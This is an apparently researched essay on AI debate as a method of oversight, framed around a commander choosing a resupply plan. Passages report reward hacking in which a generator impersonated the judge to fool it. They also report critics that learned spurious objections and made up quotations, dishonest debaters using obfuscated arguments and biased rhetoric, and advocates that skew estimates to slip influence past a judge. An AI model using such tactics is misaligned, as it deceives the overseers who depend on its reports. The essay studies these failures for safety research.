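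Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing a different kind of model may matter less than choosing a better one. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term depends only on how often each model errs. Among 15 models, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%, with another way of reading the models' internal activity.

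The same formula works for any two events, so it can also give the chance that both advocates overlook the truce. The table uses invented chances that each advocate thinks of the truce, and takes the correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 from the true-or-false claims.

| Each advocate's chance of thinking of the truce | Correlation | Chance that at least one thinks of it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.36 | 43% |
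| 30% | 0.26 | 46% |
| 30% | 0 | 51% |
| 50% | 0.36 | 66% |

Switching to another model family adds about two percentage points, while raising each advocate's own chance of finding an omission to 50% adds 23. A headquarters would therefore gain more from using advocates that search well than from using ones from different companies.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for mixed pairs. The reviewers checked 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors, some of which were missing features. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may simply reflect a better reviewer. The comparison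 is also tentative because the records of the same-model reviews lack the models' original output.

### Do different models have the same ideas?

Proposing a truce is more like brainstorming than answering an exam question. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They scored pairs of responses for similarity in meaning, with 1 for identical meaning. Responses from different models to the same request averaged 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses paired at random. When they asked for a metaphor about time, most responses compared time to a river.

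*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores exaggerate how alike the ideas are. Two responses to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score as similar even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, which the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. But neither study compared the models with people, who may also think of the river first.

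Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, and 36 other comparisons made up the rest. Most of the rare comparisons came from responses that offered several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in such responses.

For resupply, the usual answer is probably a convoy. An AI advocate asked for its single best plan may almost never name a truce, even if a truce would have been the twelfth item on a longer list. Asking for the longer list first may therefore help more than changing models, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the prompt reliably made responses more varied. But more varied plans aren't necessarily better, and a list of twenty could contain nineteen bad ones and no truce.

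### Can a model notice that something is missing?

An opponent could instead look for gaps in the planning system's list. Language models are much worse at finding gaps than at spotting errors in what the list includes.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on clinical notes. Each judge had the consultation transcript and scored two versions of the note, a clean one and a copy with a single fact removed, added or altered. A judge that always scored the flawed copy lower would get 1, and guessing would get 0.5. Eight judge designs got 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones. Rewording the instructions and taking votes among several judgements did not make the judges reliable enough to use for finding missing facts.

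Fox and colleagues propose that the model misses omissions because they leave no text for it to examine. In a separate study they cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as they caught factual errors, so the weakness may be limited to machines.

Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether the note contained each one. The more sensitive version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete notes, so it still missed most of the omissions.

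It also depended on having a transcript to show what the note should contain, and no such record exists of every feasible way to supply an outpost. An opponent could make its own list of possible plans and check which ones the planning system had left out, but it would notice that the truce was missing only if it had thought of a truce itself.

### When a critic's objections help

Critics have a better record when there is a definite answer to examine. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a proposer solved coding problems or visual logic puzzles, and a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The paper compared this setup with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer alone. It measured success by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge handles right and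 wrong solutions.

Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no significant difference in the other two. It helped only where two things were true:

- The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.
- The judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them.

In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge checked the solution for itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% with a critic present. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the first condition makes sense, because a critic adds little useful information if it classifies answers no better than the judge.

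The critics' mistakes suggest how an opponent might overlook a missing option. They approved wrong solutions more often than they reported faults that didn't exist, and on the logic puzzles they erred mostly by adopting the proposer's framing of the problem. Similarly, an opponent that reads about two convoys and an air drop before considering the problem itself may keep thinking about vehicles and routes.

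Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added maths to this work in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026) and found that debate helped in five of eight pairings. They note that the critic and judge always came from the same model family and may have shared blind spots. In one pairing, the judge scored 0.875 for recognising the right verdict when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong, so the judge may often have been following the critic rather than checking its work.

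### Training a critic by reinforcement learning

The critics in those experiments followed instructions and had no special training. The original debate proposal was to train advocates by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model through repeated trial and reward. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that earlier attempts to train debaters had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. Those attempts assigned each debater a side, so debaters often had to defend a wrong answer.

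Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a single model to play both sides of a freer game about competition-style maths problems:

1. The generator writes a solution.
2. The critic reads it and writes a critique.
3. A weaker model, which the researchers never update, acts as judge. It reads both and votes eight times on whether the generator's final answer is correct.
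4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share.

The baseline was the same game without a critic. In a third version, a program rewarded the generator for matching the true answer, to estimate the upper limit on how well any judge could train the generator.

| What the generator trained with | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
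| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the two-point gain less important than what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge, an example of reward hacking, in which a model exploits mistakes in its reward instead of doing the task better. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began impersonating the judge or the critic in inserted comments, which appeared in about 90% of its responses by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

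With a critic, the judge's verdicts continued to match the truth about equally well for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This is valuable on questions without an answer key, where developers cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

The result depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, which kept the game balanced. However, a limit may leave the critic too few words to explain a subtle error, even when a fuller explanation would help the judge. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

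Even with a limit, the critic became less candid. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Some of its objections identified steps that the generator really had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. It behaved this way even when it was told to confirm correct solutions. In a test with an even weaker judge, it routinely made up quotations from the generator's work. Letting the generator reply to the critique made that judge more reliable.

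Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge's verdicts got worse over training. They suggest that the cause may be the starting model, which could already solve most of the problems, so Wells and colleagues had to weaken it by limiting how long it could reason. Both experiments suggest that training against a critic can improve a proposer's answers, but their results differ on whether the judge stays reliable.

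It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from training the critic. Gould and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Kenton and colleagues, simulated training by selecting the best of many attempts. They found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic as well added little. In Kenton and colleagues' own preliminary runs, however, a fixed outside critic did no better than no critic.

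In a further test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do so. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. An advocate that has information about the truce may likewise have trouble convincing a commander who has already settled on a convoy.

### Criticising a plan is not the same as finding a better one

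Like a devil's advocate, a critic in these games can win without proposing anything better. A critic rewarded this way at a headquarters would also attack the truce if the planning system proposed it. It could always object that nobody can guarantee five armed groups will keep their word. A critic that learns such objections will use them against good and bad plans alike, so the commander can learn very little from the fact that it objects. Kenton and colleagues warn that the problem may be worse outside mathematics, because a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one when no answer is objectively correct.

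The question put to the judge could change the critic's incentives. If the commander asks whether the daylight convoy will work, the critic only has to describe its risks. Asking whether it is the best plan available gives the critic a reason to look for a better one, since that would be the most convincing objection. A 150-word limit would let the critic name the truce, but perhaps not show that it would hold.

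Two advocates that each propose a plan would be closer to what the commander needs. Elasky and colleagues tried a format with two proposers but abandoned it early, because debaters judged only on their final answers had no incentive to engage with each other. That matters less to a commander whose list is too short, since two plans still give her more choice than one, unless both advocates propose a convoy.

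AI debate researchers do not appear to have tested whether an advocate will name a good option that the other side left out. The nearest study is *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), which gave 13 models 164 moral dilemmas with two options each. For each dilemma, every model had to write one compromise and one alternative that reframed the problem, for a total of 4,264 alternatives. People also wrote alternatives for the same dilemmas, for comparison.

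This is similar to asking an opponent for a plan that is neither a convoy nor an air drop. But the instructions told the models to go beyond the two options, so they did not have to discover that the list was incomplete. The models also had no opposing advocate and no reward for winning. A direct test could start with planning problems for which experts know a good option, remove that option from the first system's list, and count how often an opponent proposes it. The test would also need to ask the first system what else might work, since that question alone might produce the missing option just as often.

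## Do judges choose better after hearing both sides?

Even if an opposing advocate names the truce, the commander still has to decide whether it is better than the daylight convoy, after hearing one system argue for each. Researchers have studied this part of the problem since 2022 by giving a judge a question with a known answer, letting advocates argue about it, and counting how often the judge gets it right.

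Whether debate helps judges depends largely on what it is compared with. Judges can choose better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who is deliberately wrong half the time, yet still choose worse than if they had just believed a good adviser.

### Early experiments with long texts

The first results were negative. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. They were most accurate when they saw quotations the writers had picked out but not the writers' arguments. The arguments may have failed to help because they did not respond to each other. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension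 Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

Debate worked better when judges could not see the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, argued and judged. The debaters had the whole story and could show judges short quotations that the software verified. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

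This experiment is good evidence that an opponent can correct a one-sided account of the facts. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. A commander whose planning system doesn't mention the flooded ford is in much the same position as those judges, and a second system with the same maps could report it.

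But the opponent has to argue well. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater with the right answer had left out important evidence from the story. In a quarter of them, the judge had stopped the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were then right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was bad at deceiving judges. They were right more often when an AI consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

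AI debaters soon improved. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues also hid the text from the judge. Human judges in that study reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

### What debate has to beat

In these experiments, researchers made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right only 50% of the time. Planning systems are not assigned wrong answers this way, so debate's advantage over this kind of consultancy is weak evidence about whether a commander should add an opponent to a fairly reliable system.

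In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on all nine sets of questions when AI models were the judges. They acknowledged that consultancy was probably a weak baseline, and they also compared debate with a harder one, in which the judges answered alone. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, debate helped, but giving the judge the article helped more. On questions in subjects such as maths, logic and science, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

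Judges may get much of debate's benefit from hearing a case for each answer, whether or not the advocates respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compared debate with two consultants who argued separately for opposite answers. The table shows how often an AI judge was right.

| What the judge heard | Easier questions | Harder questions |
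|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two separate consultants | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On the easier questions, nearly all of the improvement came from adding a second consultant. On the harder ones, the exchange between debaters added almost four percentage points. Judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison of debate with disagreement resolution, judges did better with separate arguments than with a debate. A commander could therefore get much of the benefit from two written cases, one for the convoy and one for the truce.

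None of this shows what happens when she already knows which plan the system recommends and that the system is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, came closer to testing that situation. They gave each of 192 people four questions, each with two possible answers, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a language model that they knew was right most of the time. When asked directly, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

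People who read both arguments ended up right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who had not read them. The difference was not statistically significant, and both groups scored below the 75% they would have got by always accepting the model's direct answer. Reading both arguments made people less inclined to move towards that answer. When that answer was wrong, they were more accurate than people who had not read the arguments, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

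An opponent may therefore be most useful when the planning system is wrong, and it can talk the commander out of a good plan when the system is right. If the system is right three times in four, the benefit of helping her recognise the fourth case has to outweigh the harm the opponent does in the other three.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues' judges knew nothing about the stories, and they began 91% of debates between 45% and 55% sure of an answer. A commander usually leans towards a plan before she hears any argument. Rahman and colleagues studied judges who already leaned one way, using disputed claims about COVID-19. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical. Each judge decided whether several claims were true or false, before and after three rounds of argument by AI advocates. The study included 448 debates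 and 448 consultancies.

| Judges' views | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its ten-point lead over consultancy came mainly from the mainstream judges, whom the single consultants often misled. Among sceptical judges, debate's lead was under five points and not statistically significant.

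The consultants were persuasive whichever side they took. When a consultant argued against a judge's initial answer, judges who had started out wrong ended up right 75% of the time, but judges who had started out right stayed right only 49% of the time. Similarly, a commander whose first idea was a truce could be talked out of it by a fluent system that argues for convoys.

### The 2026 experiments with 507 people

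People in that study had already heard a great deal about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. Its five experiments included 507 people, each of whom judged only one exchange.

Participants first chose between two statements, one true and one false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One pair of statements was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, and that the government paid for research into such flights and concluded they were not viable. Participants then either read three rounds of debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements, and chose again.

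| Procedure | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant. Of the 92 people who read a debate, 19 switched from the false statement to the true one and four switched the other way. More people switched after consultancy, 34 out of 80, but 16 moved to the true statement and 18 to the false one. Average confidence in the consultancy group still rose from 57 to 73, so a commander who feels surer after talking to a single system may be no more likely to be right.

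The 92 people in the debate group began well below the 50% they would have scored by guessing, so bad luck may have lowered their starting score and made their improvement look larger. Their final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and in groups this small, the nine-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance.

Two other groups, who read debates in the same way before discussing them, strengthen the case. Neither group's improvement was significant by itself, but accuracy among the 324 people in all three groups rose from 48% to 59%. A group that large is unlikely to reach 59% by chance. The gain of about ten points is also close to the seven that Rahman and colleagues found.

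Debate helped most when people started with a mistaken picture of the whole subject, such as the belief that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In the group of 92, these people's accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while accuracy among people with the right general picture rose from 62% to 70%. But more than half of the mistaken group still chose the false statement. Similarly, a commander who assumes that the armed groups never keep their word may hear good evidence for a truce and still send the convoy.

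### Panels of judges

A commander could also ask two officers to read the debate and give their own verdicts. Carro and colleagues estimated how well such a panel would do by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met, and counting their answers as votes. Under majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the study.

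Simple probability explains much of the advantage over a single judge. If three people are each right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them is right with probability

*p*²(3 − 2*p*)

For *p* = 0.59, the formula gives 0.63, almost exactly what majority voting achieved. The formula also shows that a majority vote is less accurate than one member if each member is right less than half the time, so a panel needs a good debate first.

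Discussing the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. In the groups that held a real discussion, accuracy was 63.0% after reading the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. When a person discussed the debate with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

### AI judges

An AI judge could sift arguments for a commander who has no time to hear them all, but the evidence on whether debate helps such judges is mixed. Rahman and colleagues gave some AI judges the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants. After debates, these judges reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the human participants. AI judges without this information did about as well as the humans.

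Carro and colleagues got less encouraging results with a range of models as judges, all less capable than the debaters. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though not by a statistically significant amount. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Many of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so the stronger judges had little to learn from the debates.

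It is also unclear how well debate works as the gap in ability between judge and debaters grows. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that stronger debaters made judges modestly more accurate. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared debate with three other tests of oversight. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates in all four tests fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

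AI judges on a panel can also talk each other out of the right answer. Carro and colleagues gave some judges a true general belief about the subject and others a false one, then let them discuss each debate. In panels of three copies of the same model, outnumbered judges who were right switched to the majority's answer 25.8% of the time, while those who were wrong switched only 17.7% of the time. Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels that mixed different models did better, and in those with seven members, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference by itself.

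### Rhetoric can move the verdict either way

The argument for debate assumes that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. This advantage could shrink if judges are also swayed by how an advocate argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people, each of whom read one AI debate about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a style of argument that exploits a known bias in human judgement, such as a preference for longer answers or technical language.

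Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used the biased rhetoric, whether or not that side was right. Judges believed the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker used the rhetoric and 50% when the second speaker did. All four styles seemed to have some effect, but the groups were too small to confirm this for any single style. The researchers had also selected versions of the debates that were likely to sway a judge, so everyday rhetoric may have less effect.

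Noticing the rhetoric may offer some protection. People who correctly identified which side had used it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But only 30% of people identified the side correctly. Experience judging debates did not reliably help, and people who knew detective stories well were no more accurate than others.

In Liu and colleagues' study, judges were right 63% of the time when the accuser of the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when that accuser spoke second. The study used only four stories and never reversed the order within a story. The gap may therefore reflect an advantage for the first speaker, or the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier to solve. In an earlier study by Carro and colleagues, AI judges mostly favoured the second speaker.

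These results need not conflict with the gains that Carro and colleagues found, because the two studies made different comparisons. Carro and colleagues compared the same people before and after a debate and found that they became more accurate on average. Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without biased rhetoric. They did not ask for a verdict before the debate or include a consultancy, so their experiment cannot show whether the debates helped.

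Both effects can occur together. For example, a debate with no special rhetoric could raise a judge's accuracy from 48% to 59%, as in the combined groups above, while biased rhetoric could shift the verdict by 8.6 points. Combining these figures only illustrates the point, because the two studies used different questions.

| Who uses the biased rhetoric | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The side that is right | about 67% |
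| Neither side | 59% |
| The side that is wrong | about 50% |

If both sides are equally likely to use it, average accuracy stays at about 59%, but the outcome of any one debate depends more on style. If only the wrong side uses it, the debate loses nearly all its benefit. A commander should therefore worry most about an unequal contest, for example between a polished commercial planning system and an opponent that her own staff put together in a month.

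The detective cases also show that a debate can leave judges close to guessing. Only about 52% of all verdicts were correct, and the figure was almost the same in debates without biased rhetoric. The researchers made the task difficult by choosing the innocent suspect whom readers of each story most suspected. Even the most confident judges were right less than half the time. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, 75% of people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right, compared with 61% of everyone in the same analysis. A commander cannot know in advance whether high confidence after a debate will be a useful sign.

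The details judges focused on may matter more than their confidence. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Most of that difference came from one story about a stolen necklace, in which marks in a carpet pointed to the thief. In that story, many judges had fixed on an innocent colonel because his baggy suit had large pockets.

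### Every experiment listed the right answer

In all of these experiments, the judge chose between two answers, one of them correct. This makes accuracy easy to measure, but the experiments can't show whether debate adds options missing from an incomplete list.

| Experiment | How the researchers chose the two answers |
|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues; Michael and colleagues | The right answer and the most tempting of three wrong ones |
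| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | The right answer and a wrong one, usually picked at random from a longer list |
| Recchia and colleagues | A right and a wrong answer to each question |
| Rahman and colleagues | "True" and "false" |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | A true statement and a false one of similar length and detail |
| Liu and colleagues | The real culprit and one innocent suspect |

Some of these researchers shortened a longer list. The questions Michael and colleagues used originally had four answers, and the detective stories had other suspects. But the researchers dropped only wrong answers, which is the opposite of what happens when a planning system leaves out the truce.

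Giving advocates more freedom does not remove the problem. Kenton and colleagues' open debates still had only two possible answers, and Jiang and colleagues' advisers could switch only to each other's answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the proposer worked out its own solution, but the judge only had to decide whether it was right.

In the resupply example, adding the missing option helps the commander more than improving her judgement does. Suppose that she has narrowed the list to the night convoy (50 points) and the daylight convoy (60 points), and that debate improves her chance of picking the better one from 48% to 59%. Her expected score rises by about one point, from 54.8 to 55.9. Even with perfect judgement, she would score only 60. If somebody adds the truce (80 points) and she tosses a coin to choose between it and the daylight convoy, her expected score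 is 70.

Better judgement still helps once the truce is on the list. If the commander chose the better option between the truce and the daylight convoy 59% of the time instead of 48%, her expected score would rise from 69.6 to 71.8. The experiments support a gain of roughly that kind, at least when the advocates know relevant facts that she does not. However, the experimenters usually told judges that one of the two answers was right, and commanders don't have that assurance.

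Asking whether the daylight convoy is the best plan available would make her task more like those in the experiments, because the question has only two possible answers, one of which must be right. But if she answered "no" without finding a better plan, the outpost would still be without supplies.

Researchers could adapt Liu and colleagues' detective stories to test whether judges accept an answer that neither side offered at first. Both sides would first accuse innocent suspects, and the researchers would count how often the judge believes a debater who then names the real culprit.

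## Arguments too complex for the judge to check

A debater in the short-story experiments could expose a false answer by quoting a sentence from the story. Debaters can rarely refute a forecast about military plans so decisively. A forecast that a truce will hold, for example, depends on a long chain of judgements about leaders, fighters and timing, and an opposing advocate may be sure that the forecast is wrong without being able to say which judgement is mistaken.

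A forecast is an obfuscated argument if it contains a flaw that neither side can feasibly find. Such forecasts cast doubt on the central claim behind debate, that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

### How a false claim survives a debate

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments from 2020 in which people debated physics problems. To qualify, judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The researchers kept changing the rules to stop dishonest tactics. For example, an honest debater could not rebut a set of true but misleading claims by attacking any single one, so the researchers added a rule that also let debaters challenge the overall impression the claims gave.

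One tactic survived all the changes. It works roughly like this:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Find a smaller claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Check that the smaller claim would help your case if people accepted it, and that an honest debater might plausibly make it.
4. Argue that the smaller claim is true and that it implies your answer.
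5. Defend each of these steps in the same way.

Suppose that a truce would hold, but the planning system argues that it would collapse. The system makes two claims:

- The new leader of one armed group is planning an ambush.
- If he is planning an ambush, the truce will collapse.

Exactly one of these claims is false. Either the leader is not planning an ambush, or he is and the truce will hold anyway, perhaps because his own fighters refuse to take part. The opponent may have good reason to believe that the truce will hold without knowing what the leader is planning. It then knows that one of the claims is false, but not which one.

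The system can split each claim again, giving four steps of which still only one is false. Barnes and Christiano prove that this can continue indefinitely in formal logic. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 steps, only one of them false. The opponent can honestly say only that each step has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics problem they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so some of the arguments may have been easier to refute than they seemed.

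### Why a sound argument looks the same

Now suppose the truce really would collapse and the planning system has a sound argument of 1,024 steps. A dishonest opponent can still insist there must be a mistake somewhere. The commander has time to check 20 steps, which she picks at random.

| | One step is false | Every step is true |
|---|---|---|
| The planning system's position | Each step is very probably right | Each step is very probably right |
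| The opponent's position | Some step is wrong, but it is impossible to say which | Some step is wrong, but it is impossible to say which |
| What the commander finds in 20 steps | No mistake, 98% of the time | No mistake |

The judge cannot solve this problem with a simple rule. If she accepts every argument in which the opponent cannot name a flaw, she will accept obfuscated arguments, but if she rejects every argument that an opponent doubts, no long argument can persuade her, even a sound one.

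The judge might ask whether a competent opponent would have found any flaw. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors without revealing them. But a dishonest debater can claim that it has no factor below some value and none above it, and the honest debater cannot say which claim is false without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could recognize this trick, because finding factors is much harder than checking the proof behind the quick test. They found no comparable way to recognize the flawed physics arguments.

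Honest arguments were also long and fragile. The researchers laid out less than half of two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 steps. In the parts they broke down fully, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was almost 100% or 96% likely. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

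Experts face this problem because they often know things from experience rather than step-by-step reasoning. A liaison officer who has watched forty truces may be rightly confident about the next one, and an AI model may have learned a similar pattern from its training data. Both may be unable to turn that knowledge into steps a commander can check.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a long argument only if random checks would probably expose a flawed one. The argument must be either short enough to search or robust enough that a few mistakes would not change its conclusion. Later researchers have pursued both possibilities.

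### Naming a better option and ruling one out

How much obfuscation matters to the commander depends on which claim the advocates are debating.

The claim that there is a better plan than the daylight convoy needs only one example to prove it. An opponent that has thought of the truce can name it immediately, without finding a flaw in the planning system's argument for the convoy. The planning system therefore can't keep the truce off the list by making that argument longer.

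"No plan is better than the daylight convoy" is a claim about every possible plan. The planning system might split it into claims that nothing better exists by road, by air or by river. An opponent that suspects a better plan exists but has not thought of it is in much the same position as the debater who knows that a number has factors but cannot find them. The opponent is worse off, though, because two ranges of numbers can cover every possible factor, while a list of categories covers every possible plan only if it ends with "and nothing of any other kind". The truce belongs in that last category, which no judge can check.

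In the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), one contributor suggests that a weak form of the problem occurs in any task like "find me the best X". An advocate offers its best answer so far, knowing that more work might produce a better one. The contributor expects that the opponent can usually win such cases if it gets more resources, and proposes testing whether the result depends on which side has more. A commander could give the opponent several times as much computing power as the planning system, then reverse the advantage. But if neither system considers negotiation, the winning plan will be a convoy or an air drop both times.

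Once somebody has named the truce, the commander has to compare it with the convoy, and obfuscation becomes a serious problem. Her scores of 80 and 60 stand for forecasts about ambushes, delays and political consequences. The planning system can no longer hide the truce, but it can argue that the truce will collapse in 1,024 plausible steps, too many for her to check.

### Doubly-efficient debate

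The most direct remedy is to ban unexplained steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) analyses debates in which one advocate writes out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check. The other advocate disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. The first advocate wins if that step is right.

A dishonest advocate can no longer rely on a large claim that nobody can settle. The honest advocate can go through the argument's steps, predict what a person would say about each, and point out the bad one. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest advocate. The honest advocate needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem would take, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

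People do not always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for uncertain judgements. In their example, a review of studies on caffeine and learning, the first advocate might estimate that 75% of people would find a serious flaw in a particular study. If the opponent objects, the judge asks a sample of people and checks whether close to 75% of them find one. The honest side wins at least 60% of debates, and repeating the debate makes the overall result more reliable.

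This version works only if small errors in the estimates cannot add up to a large error in the conclusion. An average of many yes-or-no answers meets this condition because a few wrong answers hardly change it, but whether the number of yeses is odd does not, because a single wrong answer reverses it. The proof's formulas also require millions of human judgements to settle one objection, even if errors do not grow at all between the estimates and the conclusion. The proof shows that this number need not increase with the length of the argument, but it does not provide a procedure that a headquarters could use.

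Holland and colleagues identify another weakness in this version. The judge tolerates small errors in the estimates, so an advocate can skew all of them slightly in a chosen direction and still win. Each estimate then carries a little information about some other matter, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A planning system might fairly win a debate about convoys while using this freedom to influence what the commander thinks about truces. The proposed countermeasure is to check for a consistent skew across several rounds, as well as checking individual estimates.

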